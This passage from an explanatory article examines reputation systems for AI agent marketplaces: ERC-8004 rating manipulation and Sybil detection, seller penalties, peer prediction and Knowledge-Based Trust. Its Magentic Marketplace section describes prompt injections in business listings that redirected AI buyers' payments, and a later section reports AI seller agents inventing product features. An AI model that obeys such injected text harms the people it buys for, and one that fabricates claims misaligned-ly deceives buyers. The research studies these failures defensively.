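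The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, is much less vulnerable to this. Suppose an agent has ratings of 88, 90, 91, 93 and 98, with a mean of 92 and a median of 91. Adding a rating of −460 reduces the mean to 0 but the median only to 90.5, because an extremely low rating affects the median no more than any other rating below the middle. An attacker would need about as many false ratings as there are honest ones to move the median wherever they liked.

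If the registry limited ratings to between 0 and 100, the attacker would need several false ratings to move the mean. The number of 100s needed to reach the target is

*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (100 − *τ*)

rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs 4 × 10 / 10 = 4 more ratings of 100 to reach 90.

When the scale has limits, the median offers no extra protection against inflated ratings, and can be easier to inflate than the mean. Suppose the four honest ratings are 75, 78, 82 and 85. Three ratings of 100 raise the median to 85, a fourth raises it to 92.5 and a fifth to 100, whereas the mean needs twelve ratings of 100 just to reach 95. The median still protects better against slander. Three ratings of 0 would reduce this agent's mean to about 46, but its median only to 75.

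Most agents have so few ratings that neither method helps much. Rated agents averaged 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. For tags that appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, Xiong and colleagues calculated how many perfect ratings would raise each agent's mean to 90. On every chain, the median agent needed one, and between 68 and 88 percent of agents needed five or fewer.

The median fee for submitting one rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base. The researchers also estimated what agents on Base had earned through x402. Among agents whose payments they could trace, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a rating there. Past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain, and businesses this small give few people a reason to defraud their customers. The low cost of ratings would matter much more if agents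 began to use these scores for larger purchases.

Xiong and colleagues also propose limiting each reviewer's influence, because one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. This would stop the crudest manipulation, but a reviewer could get around the limit by using many addresses.

### Ratings without proof of payment

A reviewer can attach proof that it paid for a service, or a reference to the task the agent performed, but 98.7 percent of ratings on Ethereum, 99.3 percent on Base and all of those on BSC had neither.

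Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether each reviewer on Base had made any payment of the kind x402 uses, to anyone, during the study period. Only 6.2 percent had, and the others wrote 94.9 percent of the ratings. Those others may have used free services or paid in some other way, so this doesn't prove that they invented their ratings, but a buyer can't tell whether they did.

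Singh expects serious users to count only ratings with proof of payment, and Xiong and colleagues would require evidence of a real dealing. But the registry does not currently check these proofs, and even a real payment may not show whom the reviewer paid. On Base, 669 ratings included a code that led to an x402 payment. All but one of those payments went into the same shared account, owned by a marketplace called the Agent Commerce Protocol. The marketplace holds the money until the job is done, then pays the seller from that account. Since the original payment doesn't identify the job, an outsider can't match it to the agent that received the rating.

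Even if payments identified the agent, a fraudster could pay itself through fake buyers, the attack Anduin was designed to resist. A marketplace can make fake sales more expensive by keeping a share of each payment. With a 5 percent commission, 1,000 euros of fake sales would cost the fraudster 50 euros, but honest sellers would pay the same commission on their real sales.

Requiring proof would also cause trouble for some honest users. A participant in another part of the *ERC-8004* thread describes a company that keeps its money with a regulated custodian. The custodian signs the payments, so the payment history builds up under the custodian's key, and the company loses that history if it moves its money elsewhere. OB-David thinks verified dealings would make the records more reliable but worries that requiring them would drive away genuine participants.

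### Reviewers with the same source of funds

A new address needs currency to pay the fee for submitting a rating, and somebody usually has to send it that currency. The blockchain records which address was the first to do so. Xiong and colleagues used these records to look for reviewers that might belong to the same party. If address A was the first to fund B, and B was the first to fund C, they put B and C in the same group. They also connected groups across the three chains. They flagged the reviewers in these groups as Sybils and recalculated the agents' scores without those reviewers' ratings.

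| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left without any ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The BSC figures are based on only 76 reviewers, so 59.2 percent is 45 of them. One group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings, nearly three-quarters of the chain's total, and 73 percent of those ratings were exactly 70.

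Among agents that still had ratings after the flagged ones were removed, the median agent's score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, which suggests that the flagged ratings had inflated it. On BSC the median agent's score rose by 9.1 points because the flagged ratings there had mostly lowered scores. Whoever wrote those may have been running an automated rating service rather than promoting particular agents. A buyer should still count the ratings from 20 addresses under one controller as a single opinion.

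Shared funding is good evidence of a common owner when the reviewers also behave alike. On Base, the team traced 80 reviewer addresses to one operator, which had funded them through a smart contract (a program on the blockchain). Each address gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 never made another transaction. The figures in the table exclude funding that came through contracts, so they may well not include this group.

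Shared funding alone does not prove common ownership, though. If two strangers buy their first currency from the same exchange, the exchange's address may be the first funder of both. Xiong and colleagues excluded contracts as funders, but they don't mention excluding the ordinary addresses of exchanges. A wallet app that pays new users' first fees could create the same pattern, and the designers of ERC-8004 wanted companies to be able to pay the fees for their customers' reviews.

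This problem may have affected the ratings that included proof of payment. On Base, 92.6 percent of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers can put anything in the proof field. But most of these proofs referred to real payments through a single marketplace, so the marketplace, or a service connected with it, may have funded many customers' addresses.

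The proposed remedy is to limit the total influence of each group of addresses with shared funding, and to extend the ban on rating oneself to the owner's whole group. Limiting influence is a better response to uncertain evidence than deleting the ratings. But it would still reduce the influence of thousands of unrelated people if they had only funded their addresses from the same exchange, and a fraudster could avoid the limit by using several exchanges.

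### What free identities cost honest newcomers

Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting addresses and agents that have no history, but this also hurts honest newcomers, as it did under SPORAS. That harm is hard to avoid. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept worse treatment until they have a good record, and Friedman and Resnick proved in 2001 that no other arrangement can sustain much more cooperation in a large population whose members meet at random and sometimes make mistakes.

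Suppose a translator could gain 80 euros by taking the potter's money and sending back nonsense. If new translators have to charge 5 euros less for each of their first twenty jobs, starting again costs 100 euros, so cheating once isn't worthwhile. But every honest newcomer also loses 100 euros. And if somebody is selling an established ERC-8004 identity for 50 euros, a cheat can buy it instead of starting again and still come out 30 euros ahead.

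An agent's record also stays on one chain, so an agent that registers on another chain starts there with no ratings. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, and the agents' scores on the two chains were essentially unrelated. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's identities across chains, describes an owner with a single agent that has three ID numbers and three separate reputations.

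Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees. A fee lets a community trust newcomers straight away, but it keeps out people who expect to earn little. Several participants in the ERC-8004 discussion propose a similar measure, a stake, which is a deposit that an agent gets back if it behaves. Anyone creating ten thousand false agents would have to make ten thousand deposits. In one version, an agent that wants more valuable jobs has to deposit more. If a client complains and a majority of independent judges agree, the agent loses part of its deposit, and some of that compensates the client.

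A deposit deters cheating only if the agent expects to lose more than it gains. If cheating brings in *g*, and *q* is the chance that somebody notices and the judges agree, the deposit must be more than *g*/*q*. For a gain of 80 euros and an even chance of losing the deposit, the deposit must be above 160 euros. If the chance is only 5 percent, it must be above 1,600 euros, which few small translation services would want to lock up. The potter can't read Japanese, so the chance in her case may be closer to 5 percent.

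Stakes work better when a computer can repeat the job and get exactly the same result. In AgentChain, one of the systems described in the forum, the provider and a challenger compare their records of a calculation and repeatedly narrow down where they disagree. For a calculation of four billion steps, eleven rounds are enough to find a single disputed step, which a program can then check. Whoever was wrong loses their deposit. No such procedure exists for judging whether a contract reads well in Japanese. In AgentBond, three reviewers decide disputes by majority. Both systems were running on test networks, so neither shows how people behave when they can lose real money.

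Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers could put down stakes too, and lose them if someone successfully disputes their ratings. This would make false praise more expensive, but it might discourage honest complaints, because a client who received a bad translation would have to risk money to say so.

Whatever the register's rules, a buyer can limit its own losses. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score doesn't limit how much money a buyer puts at risk. The potter's agent could first pay a new translator 5 euros for one paragraph and have someone else check it before paying for the full contract.

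### Changes since the study

The standard was still a draft in September 2026, according to Singh, and its designers had already redesigned it once. The redesign loosened the rating rules, which had limited scores to between 0 and 100. In the October version of their study, Xiong and colleagues still recommend fixed scales, compulsory evidence and stakes for the next revision.

The Validation Registry has made less progress. Xiong and colleagues found no working version on any main network during their study, and in April 2026 Quicknode listed it as "mainnet pending". Singh reported in September that the designers had withdrawn it to rework it with specialists in hardware attestation. Agents that need such checks now have to arrange them with individual companies.

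Developers have suggested changes to *ERC-8004*. *ERC-8294*, a draft extension, would let a network of independent validators replace a single validator, which an agent might bribe. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer who runs an automated reviewer of financial trades asks for standard labels for different kinds of checks. A validator that has rerun a calculation and one that has only given an opinion can both give a score of 78, and without a label a buyer could mistake the opinion for a test result.

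## Markets in which AI agents buy and sell

Ratings like those in ERC-8004 help a buyer only if the buyer's agent compares providers before it pays. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents do this in a simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, where language models act for customers and for businesses. The market has no ratings, so a customer's agent can judge businesses only by their own descriptions and answers.

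### Searching, comparing and paying

In one example, a customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches the market and gets a list of restaurants' names and descriptions. It messages some of the restaurants to ask about dishes, prices and seating. A restaurant's agent can reply with an offer that lists items, quantities and prices. The customer's agent buys by paying for one of these offers.

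Bansal and colleagues measured how much each customer gained from a purchase:

*utility* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is the value to the customer of getting everything she asked for, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase meets the whole request and 0 if anything is missing, and *P* is the price. If flautas cost $11 on average, *V* is $22. A customer who wants seating and music gains $12 by paying $10 at a restaurant that has both, but loses $10 if the restaurant has no music. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all purchases.

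With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did better than both choosing at random among restaurants that serve the right dishes and choosing the cheapest of them. When the market instead gave each agent the three best matches, several models came close to the highest possible total.

Agents did worse when they received longer lists of search results. When the limit rose from 3 results to 100, welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more than a hundred and still did worse. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more options talk to more unsuitable businesses, receive poor offers early and accept them.

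### First offers, false credentials and prompt injection

To test how easily a business could mislead the agents, the researchers added false claims to some descriptions. Some included invented credentials, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide, or a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers. Others included warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. The researchers also tested two prompt injections. The first was an instruction to choose the restaurant being described, and the second, stronger one contained claims of an emergency and an FBI investigation into competitors.

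The table combines these results with the share of purchases in which each model took the first offer it received. Most of those shares come from *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's post about the study.

| Model | Took the first offer | Effect of false credentials and invented popularity | Effect of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | Almost none | Almost none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | Little | The strong version cut honest businesses' average payments to 1.6 out of 3 in the restaurant test |
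| GPT-4.1 | 60% (contractors) | Little | Little |
| GPT-4o | 100% | Some | Up to all payments redirected |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | Large | Up to all payments redirected |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | Large | Up to all payments redirected |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every false claim but nearly always took the first offer, so an agent that resists manipulation does not necessarily compare offers.

The first-offer shares are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 15 purchases. That is enough to show a strong preference, but the study's estimate of a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business is very rough. With GPT-4.1, the first offer from a contractor was only 4.5 times as likely to win as the third. Taking the first offer does no harm if the later ones are no better. The danger is that businesses will find it more profitable to answer quickly than to improve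 their service or lower their prices.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October audit of AI shopping agents, also found a strong bias towards the first option. It measures a marketing cue by the price increase the cue can offset. For example, if agents choose an 11-euro bowl labelled "bestseller" as often as the same bowl at 10 euros without the label, the label is worth one euro to the seller. The agents responded more to some cues than to others, and their pattern of responses differed from human shoppers'.

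### Sellers that invent product features

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI sellers that wrote false claims themselves, whereas researchers wrote the false claims in Microsoft's market. The products came from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each agent saw some of a product's true features and its competitors' listings, then wrote its own listing. Suppose the potter's bowls are not dishwasher-safe, but two competitors advertise bowls that are. If her agent adds "dishwasher-safe" to her listing, the claim counts as invented because it is not in the product's full record.

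Under competitive pressure, agents told to list only genuine features still invented 63 to 80 percent of the features they added. The study describes this as inventing features in most listings, but the rate is a share of added features, not of listings. Rewording the instruction didn't reliably help. In one test, warning agents that false claims would bring complaints and a lower rating reduced the rate to 48 percent for GPT-4.1-mini and 43 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 stayed above 70 percent.

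These figures probably overstate how often agents would lie under ordinary instructions. One version of the competitive pressure gave the agent the "ONLY objective" of beating competitors, and another included the instruction to "Ignore generic disclaimers". An agent could easily take either as permission to disregard the request for honesty. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated market for goods sold between consumers, includes milder pressure. It keeps the instruction to describe goods truthfully and adds targets, such as three sales within five simulated days.

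Invented product features swayed AI buyers in an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who showed four models an honest listing and a padded one for the same product. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the padded listing at least 95 percent of the time. Gemma 3 chose it 80 percent of the time when it had one false feature, and more often when it had several. The buyers could not check the claims, so the padded listing looked like the better product.

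### A penalty based on complaints

A marketplace usually can't check such claims either. It sees complaints, but some misled buyers never complain, and some buyers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues therefore designed CARP, a rule that lowers a seller's rating according to its complaints:

*P* = *c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*)

*P* is the amount the seller's rating drops after a round of sales. The current rating, *r*, runs from 0 to 1 and appears to the seller as 0 to 5 stars. *D* is the complaint rate, *τ* is the complaint rate allowed without penalty, *λ* sets how much harsher the penalty is for highly rated sellers, and *c* sets the penalty's overall strength. Each round, the rating also recovers by a fixed fraction of its distance from five stars.

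The term max(0, *D* − *τ*) protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In the simulation, about 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain, and *τ* is 7.5 percent. Without this allowance, an honest seller would lose part of its rating in every round. Suppose the penalty were *cD*, with *c* at 0.5, and ratings recovered by a tenth of the distance to five stars each round. The honest seller's rating would settle where the loss equals the recovery, at 1 − 0.5 × 0.05/0.1 = 0.75, or 3.75 stars.

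The formula includes the term 1 + *λr* because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so those it misleads are less likely to notice and complain. Yang and colleagues set *λ* at about 3.6, which assumes that a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with no stars as about one with five. The penalty for each complaint above *τ* is therefore 4.6 times as large for the five-star seller.

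They let the marketplace choose *c*. The table below shows how the rule treats an honest seller and a dishonest one when *c* is 0.5 and the recovery is left out. The last row shows the dishonest seller with a lower rating and the same complaint rate.

| Seller | Current rating | Complaints | *D* − *τ*, or 0 | 1 + *λr* | Penalty | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.5 stars | 5% | 0 | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
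| Dishonest | 4.5 stars | 12.5% | 0.05 | 4.24 | 0.106 | 0.53 |
| Dishonest | 1 star | 12.5% | 0.05 | 1.72 | 0.043 | 0.22 |

Under Yang and colleagues' own formulas, the higher multiplier removes only part of the advantage that trusted liars would otherwise have, although they argue that it removes all of it. Suppose two sellers each mislead half their buyers, and 90 percent of those misled by a seller with no stars complain, compared with about 20 percent for a seller with five. Including mistaken complaints, 47.5 percent of the first seller's buyers complain and 12.3 percent of the second's. The seller with no stars gets a penalty of 0.40*c*. The five-star seller gets 0.22*c*, up from 0.05*c* without the multiplier. The multiplier makes up for the missing complaints, but subtracting the forgiven 7.5 percent still removes a much larger share of a low complaint rate than of a high one.

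### What the penalty and the reflection prompt achieved

Yang and colleagues compared CARP with five other rules and with having no penalty, in markets of 30 sellers over five rounds. They scored each option on the share of buyers who were misled and the share of sales that honest sellers lost to mistaken complaints. CARP had the best combined score with all four models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96 percent under the beta formula that Cairn adapts, 91 percent under a strong flat penalty and 89 percent under CARP without the forgiven rate.

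All these tests included a second mechanism, SPARC, which adds a note to a seller's prompt after its rating falls. The note says that a change the seller made in its last listing is hurting its rating and sales, and that the seller should reverse the change. It doesn't mention honesty or identify the false claim.

A separate test showed how much of the change in the sellers' behaviour came from the note. The agents in it had instructions to maximise long-run sales and none to be honest. Some received SPARC's note, while others received a note of similar length, at the same times, about organising their work. With the neutral note, the penalty made almost no difference to how much the agents lied. With SPARC's note and the penalty together, fabrication fell sharply:

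| Models | Drop in the fabrication rate with the penalty and SPARC |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 | 57 and 62 percentage points |
| GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 and 34 percentage points |

These results are for a version that keeps the reminder in the prompt for the rest of the run. Without it, agents went back to lying once their ratings recovered.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as honesty out of self-interest, because the agents changed only when lying lost them sales. They point out that the fabrication rate stayed near 50 percent even when the agents were told in every round how false claims lead to complaints and lost sales. But SPARC's note also includes an instruction to undo the last change, and the lasting version adds an instruction not to bring it back. The neutral note has no such instructions, so the comparison can't show whether the agents were protecting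 their sales or following instructions.

A marketplace that uses the method can lower a seller's rating, but the seller's owner controls the agent's prompt and can leave the note out. The lower rating would still protect some buyers, because sellers with low ratings make fewer sales, but there is little evidence that it would make the sellers honest.

### When complaints are a poor guide

The complaint rates in the simulation are assumptions. A marketplace could estimate the rate of mistaken complaints from its least-criticised sellers, if enough of them are honest. It can't measure how many misled buyers stay silent, because it doesn't know who was misled, so *λ* depends on a guess.

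A careful liar can also keep complaints against it just below *τ* and avoid any penalty. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a seller would do little harm at the original rates, scoring 0.023 on a scale where 1 means that every buyer is misled. The score rises to 0.088 if only 30 percent of misled buyers complain, and to 0.125 if mistaken complaints are four times as common. The rule stops working if misled buyers complain hardly more often than satisfied ones. The potter's translator is in roughly that position, since a client who can't read Japanese has no reason to complain about a wrong return period.

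The model treats unjustified complaints as mistakes, but a competitor could file them on purpose, perhaps through false identities like those on ERC-8004. In the example above, raising an honest seller's complaint rate from 5 to 12.5 percent would lower its rating by half a star. The best-rated sellers would lose the most because of the multiplier. Yang and colleagues leave tests in a live market and collusion between sellers to future work.

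### What a good reputation was worth on eBay

CARP deters lying only if a lower rating costs the seller enough money, and the simulation assumes that buyers prefer highly rated sellers. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured this preference among real buyers. One of the researchers, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with an eBay score above 2,000. He prepared pairs of similar lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names. He described, packed and shipped them all with the same care.

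Across 198 pairs, 63 percent of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56 percent of those listed under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1 percent more to the established seller, or $1.23 on a typical lot of about $15. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 1 percent less to 19 percent more. Some of the premium may have come from repeat customers who remembered Swanson's service. People who had previously left him feedback made up 24 percent of the bidders on lots under his established name (counting a bidder once per lot), compared with 11 percent for the new names.

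A premium this small discourages cheating only if the seller expects to stay in business. A seller who could keep a buyer's $15 and send nothing would need about twelve more sales at the higher price to earn as much from a good reputation.

In a smaller experiment with 35 pairs, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new sellers one or two bad reviews. The reviews had no measurable effect on sales or prices, although bad reviews had been a useful warning in earlier eBay data. Among sellers with 5 to 20 good reviews in that data, 2.5 percent of sales went badly if the seller had one earlier complaint or neutral review, compared with 0.7 percent if it had none. The researchers attribute the lack of effect mainly to how few buyers clicked through to read the reviews. At the time, eBay's listings showed only the number of good reviews minus bad ones, so a seller with 14 good and 2 bad looked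 much like one with 12 good. An AI agent could read every review in a moment, but that doesn't help if it has already accepted the first offer.

### Paying raters when nobody can check the truth

Buyers also need a reason to report their experiences honestly, since a review takes time and mostly helps other people. A marketplace could pay for reviews that match the next buyer's, but this can reward lying. A buyer who has a bad experience with a popular seller may still expect the next buyer to be satisfied, and would then earn more by leaving a good review.

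*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposes a different payment, called peer prediction. The marketplace uses each person's report to forecast the next person's, then pays the first person according to how accurate the forecast was.

Suppose half of all translators are good and half are poor. Good ones satisfy 85 percent of their clients and poor ones 45 percent. A satisfied client has probably found a good translator, so the chance that the next client will also be satisfied is 71 percent. After a dissatisfied client, it is 54 percent. These are the forecasts that the marketplace makes from the two possible reports. One way to score a forecast is to take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the next client actually reported. If everyone else is honest, a client can expect these scores on average:

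| The client's experience | Score for reporting "satisfied" | Score for reporting "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Dissatisfied | −0.75 | −0.69 |

The honest report earns more in both rows. Under payment for agreement, the dissatisfied client would have reported satisfaction, because the next client is more likely than not to be satisfied. Here that report would produce a forecast of 71 percent, which the client knows is too high. The client doesn't have to calculate anything but must trust the marketplace to forecast correctly. The marketplace can avoid negative payments by adding the same amount to every score.

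It can also multiply the scores to reward clients for checking, but this may be expensive. In the example, a client who checks the translation and reports honestly scores an average of −0.63, while one who reports "satisfied" without looking scores −0.66. The difference before rounding is 0.024, so if checking costs a client one euro of effort, each point must be worth about 42 euros. A client's payment could then vary by 38 euros depending on what the next client reports.

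The method's main weakness is that raters can also reach a stable agreement without being honest. If every client always reports "satisfied", each forecast of 71 percent comes true and everyone scores −0.34, much better than the −0.63 they would average by being honest. A client who instead reported a bad translation would drop to −0.62. The marketplace would therefore pay more for reports that contain no information than for honest ones.

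To prevent collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest waiting until the reports are in and then choosing at random which rater each one is compared with, or occasionally hiring an outside expert. They also show how to fund each rater's score from another rater's, so that the group as a whole can't gain by colluding. But if everyone else reports "satisfied", an individual rater still does best by reporting the same, and saves the effort of checking. AI raters might settle on the same answer without planning to collude, especially if they all run on the same language model.

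## Knowledge-Based Trust, which rates websites by their facts

Peer prediction compares one person's report with another's because the marketplace can't check either against the truth. An agent has a similar problem when websites conflict. It needs to identify the reliable sites, but those are the ones whose facts are mostly true, and it hasn't yet determined which facts are true.

Truth discovery means jointly estimating which claims are true and which sources are reliable. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) used it at Google to score millions of websites by how accurate their facts were. They built on a method from *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009).

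### Estimating facts and sites together

The method starts with a guess about the sites and corrects it repeatedly. Suppose the potter's agent is looking up when four old potteries opened, and three websites give these years:

| Pottery | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1824 | 1824 | 1842 |
| Second | 1901 | 1910 | 1901 |
| Third | 1886 | 1886 | 1868 |
| Fourth | 1935 | 1953 | 1939 |

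The agent first assumes that every site is right 80 percent of the time. It then calculates how likely each year is to be correct, given which sites support it. If there are ten possible wrong years for each pottery, a year that two sites support has a 97 percent chance of being correct. The three sites each give a different year for the fourth pottery, so each of those years has a 31 percent chance.

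Next, the agent re-estimates each site's accuracy as the average probability of its answers. Site A gets 0.81, site B 0.57 and site C 0.33. The agent then recalculates the probability of each year with these accuracies. The probability of site A's answer, 1935, rises from 31 to 61 percent, although no other site supports it. This raises site A's estimated accuracy, and after two more rounds the probability of 1935 reaches 80 percent.

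If the agent kept going, site A's estimated accuracy would climb towards 1, which is far more confidence than agreement on three dates can justify. The method works better with hundreds of facts, because a careless site is then unlikely to look accurate by luck.

### What an accurate site's vote is worth

In the 2009 model, a source with accuracy *A* gives the true answer with probability *A*. If there are *n* possible wrong answers, all equally likely, it gives any particular one of them with probability (1 − *A*)/*n*. The source is therefore *nA*/(1 − *A*) times as likely to give an answer if that answer is true as if it is false. For independent sources these ratios multiply, so the agent can add their logarithms. Each source's vote has the weight

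*weight* = ln(*nA* / (1 − *A*))

With *n* = 10, a source with an accuracy of 0.95 has a weight of 5.25, while two sources with an accuracy of 0.5 have a combined weight of 4.61. If the two agree with each other and contradict the first, the agent should believe the first. Its answer has a 64 percent chance of being true, compared with 33 percent for theirs. If a third source with an accuracy of 0.5 agreed with the two, the agent should believe them instead.

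A source that is wrong half the time still gets a fairly large weight because two such sources would seldom pick the same one of the ten possible wrong answers. The weight falls to zero at an accuracy of 1 in 11, the accuracy of random guessing. IAM, which won the ART competition, instead weighted opinions by the size of their errors. This method suits prices better than it suits answers that are simply right or wrong.

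### When two sites share a mistake

These weights assume that sites make mistakes independently, but false reports also spread by copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

The 2009 method detects copiers by looking for shared errors. Two accurate sites will often give the same correct answer independently, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each site is wrong about 20 percent of facts, there are ten possible wrong answers for each fact, and a copier takes 80 percent of its answers from the other site. The agent starts with a 20 percent probability that one of the two sites copies from the other. The table shows how a single fact changes that probability.

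| What the two sites give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | 23% |
| The same false answer | 0.004 | 0.16 | 91% |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | 5% |

After one shared error, the agent counts the first site's vote in full. It reduces the second site's vote by the chance that the site copied this answer, which is 0.91 × 0.8, or 0.73, so the two sites together have 1.27 votes. The second site keeps some influence because it may have done its own research. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) calculates that a report known to be a verbatim copy should add nothing.

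The agent can recognise a shared error only if it knows which values are true, so the method re-estimates copying in every round, along with facts and accuracies. In an example from Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five. Another has several errors, and two more copy from it. A simple vote gets three employers wrong. Weighting votes by accuracy alone would do worse, because the copied source and one of its copiers would look the most accurate. When the method also detects copying, it has all five employers right by the fourth round. By the eleventh, it rates the accuracy of the good source at 0.97 and that of the copied source at 0.40.

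The three researchers also tested the method on 877 online bookshops that listed the authors of computer science books. They compared the results with the covers of 100 books:

| Method | Books with the right authors |
|---|---|
| Simple vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy | 79% |
| Copy detection | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with some credit for similar answers | 89% |

The bookshop that was probably copied by the most other shops, about 17, had an estimated accuracy of only 0.55. It listed 1,024 books, while the average shop listed 28, so others may have copied from it because it was large.

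### Rating 5.6 million websites

To apply truth discovery to the whole web, Google needed programs, called extractors, that could find facts in ordinary pages. Extractors produce triples like those of the Semantic Web, such as (Barack Obama) (nationality) (USA). Extractors make far more mistakes than the websites do, so a site could get a bad score because of an extractor's error.

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues illustrate this with eight pages and five extractors. Four of the pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. But the extractors report "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times, so counting their reports would produce a tie.

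Knowledge-Based Trust therefore estimates separately whether a page really contains a fact and whether the fact is true. Let *R* be the chance that an extractor reports a fact that is on the page, and *Q* the chance that it reports one that isn't. Its vote on whether the page contains the fact is

ln(*R*/*Q*) if it reports the fact

ln((1 − *R*)/(1 − *Q*)) if it doesn't

On the first page, four extractors report "USA" and their votes add up to 11.7, so the page almost certainly contains it. On the sixth page, only a poor extractor reports "USA", which adds 0.4. The better extractors miss very little, so their not reporting it lowers the total to −9.4, and the poor extractor almost certainly misread the page.

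That leaves four pages for "USA" and two for "Kenya". If each page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong answers, the probability that "USA" is correct is 99.5 percent. A site's score is the average probability that its facts are true, with less weight for facts that it may not contain.

The Google team applied this method to 2.8 billion triples that 16 extractors had found on more than two billion pages. About three-quarters of the pages yielded fewer than five triples, too few to judge a page by, so one version of the method pools such pages with others from the same site. The team could score 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, and 52 percent of the websites scored above 0.8.

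To check the scores, the researchers chose 100 websites at random from those above 0.9 and examined ten facts from each. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Of the other 15, twelve had too many trivial facts, and the rest had facts unrelated to the site's subject or errors by the extractors. None failed because its facts were false. This is good evidence that a high score means accurate facts, but the researchers did no similar check on low-scoring sites, so some of those may have deserved higher scores.

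The scores were almost uncorrelated with PageRank, which is based on links. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust. An agent that relied on links alone would overlook many accurate but obscure sites.

The method separated true facts from false ones much better when its starting accuracies came from comparing sites with Freebase, a database of known facts, than when every site started at 0.8. Its score on a standard measure of this rose from 0.44 to 0.69, where 1 is perfect. The test also used Freebase to decide which facts were true, so it probably overstates the improvement.

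### Where the method fails

This method would have trouble with exchange rates because they change, and the 2009 model covers only facts that stay the same, such as the author of a book. Two rate sites can disagree simply because one updates hourly and the other daily. Two slow sites that both show yesterday's rate would look like copiers because they share an "error". In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) studied stock and flight data, which they had expected to be fairly clean. They found a lot of inconsistency between sources, some of which had quite low accuracy.

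The method also needs several sources that cover the same facts. If only two websites give the firing temperature of a rare glaze, and they disagree, the agent has to judge them by their record on other facts. But a site that is always right about the opening dates of potteries may be unreliable on glazes.

Opinions don't fit the model, because it assumes each question has one true answer. Even some factual questions have several true answers, such as who somebody's children are, but the Google team kept the assumption for these because it worked well enough in practice.

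Trivial facts are a more serious weakness, since a website can use them to earn a good score easily. Most of the facts on one Hindi film site in Google's check were like "the language of this film is Hindi". A dishonest site could publish 99 such facts and one profitable lie. If the method correctly estimates the site's accuracy at 0.99, the lie gets a weight of 6.9, about as much as three honest sites with an accuracy of 0.5 combined.

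Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava simulated groups of dishonest sources that tried to outvote 25 others. Even 1,000 dishonest sources could not get one falsehood accepted if all but one of them were exact copies. But four were enough if they were accurate about everything else and the copiers changed a fifth of their answers. Getting five falsehoods accepted took more than 700 such sources, probably because each extra shared error made the copying easier to detect. Copy detection is therefore weakest against someone who needs only one lie to be accepted, such as a false bank account number for a supplier.

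Knowledge-Based Trust does not check whether sites copy their data from others. The Google researchers noted that some do, but nobody had yet made copy detection work for billions of pages.

### Weighing documents for language models

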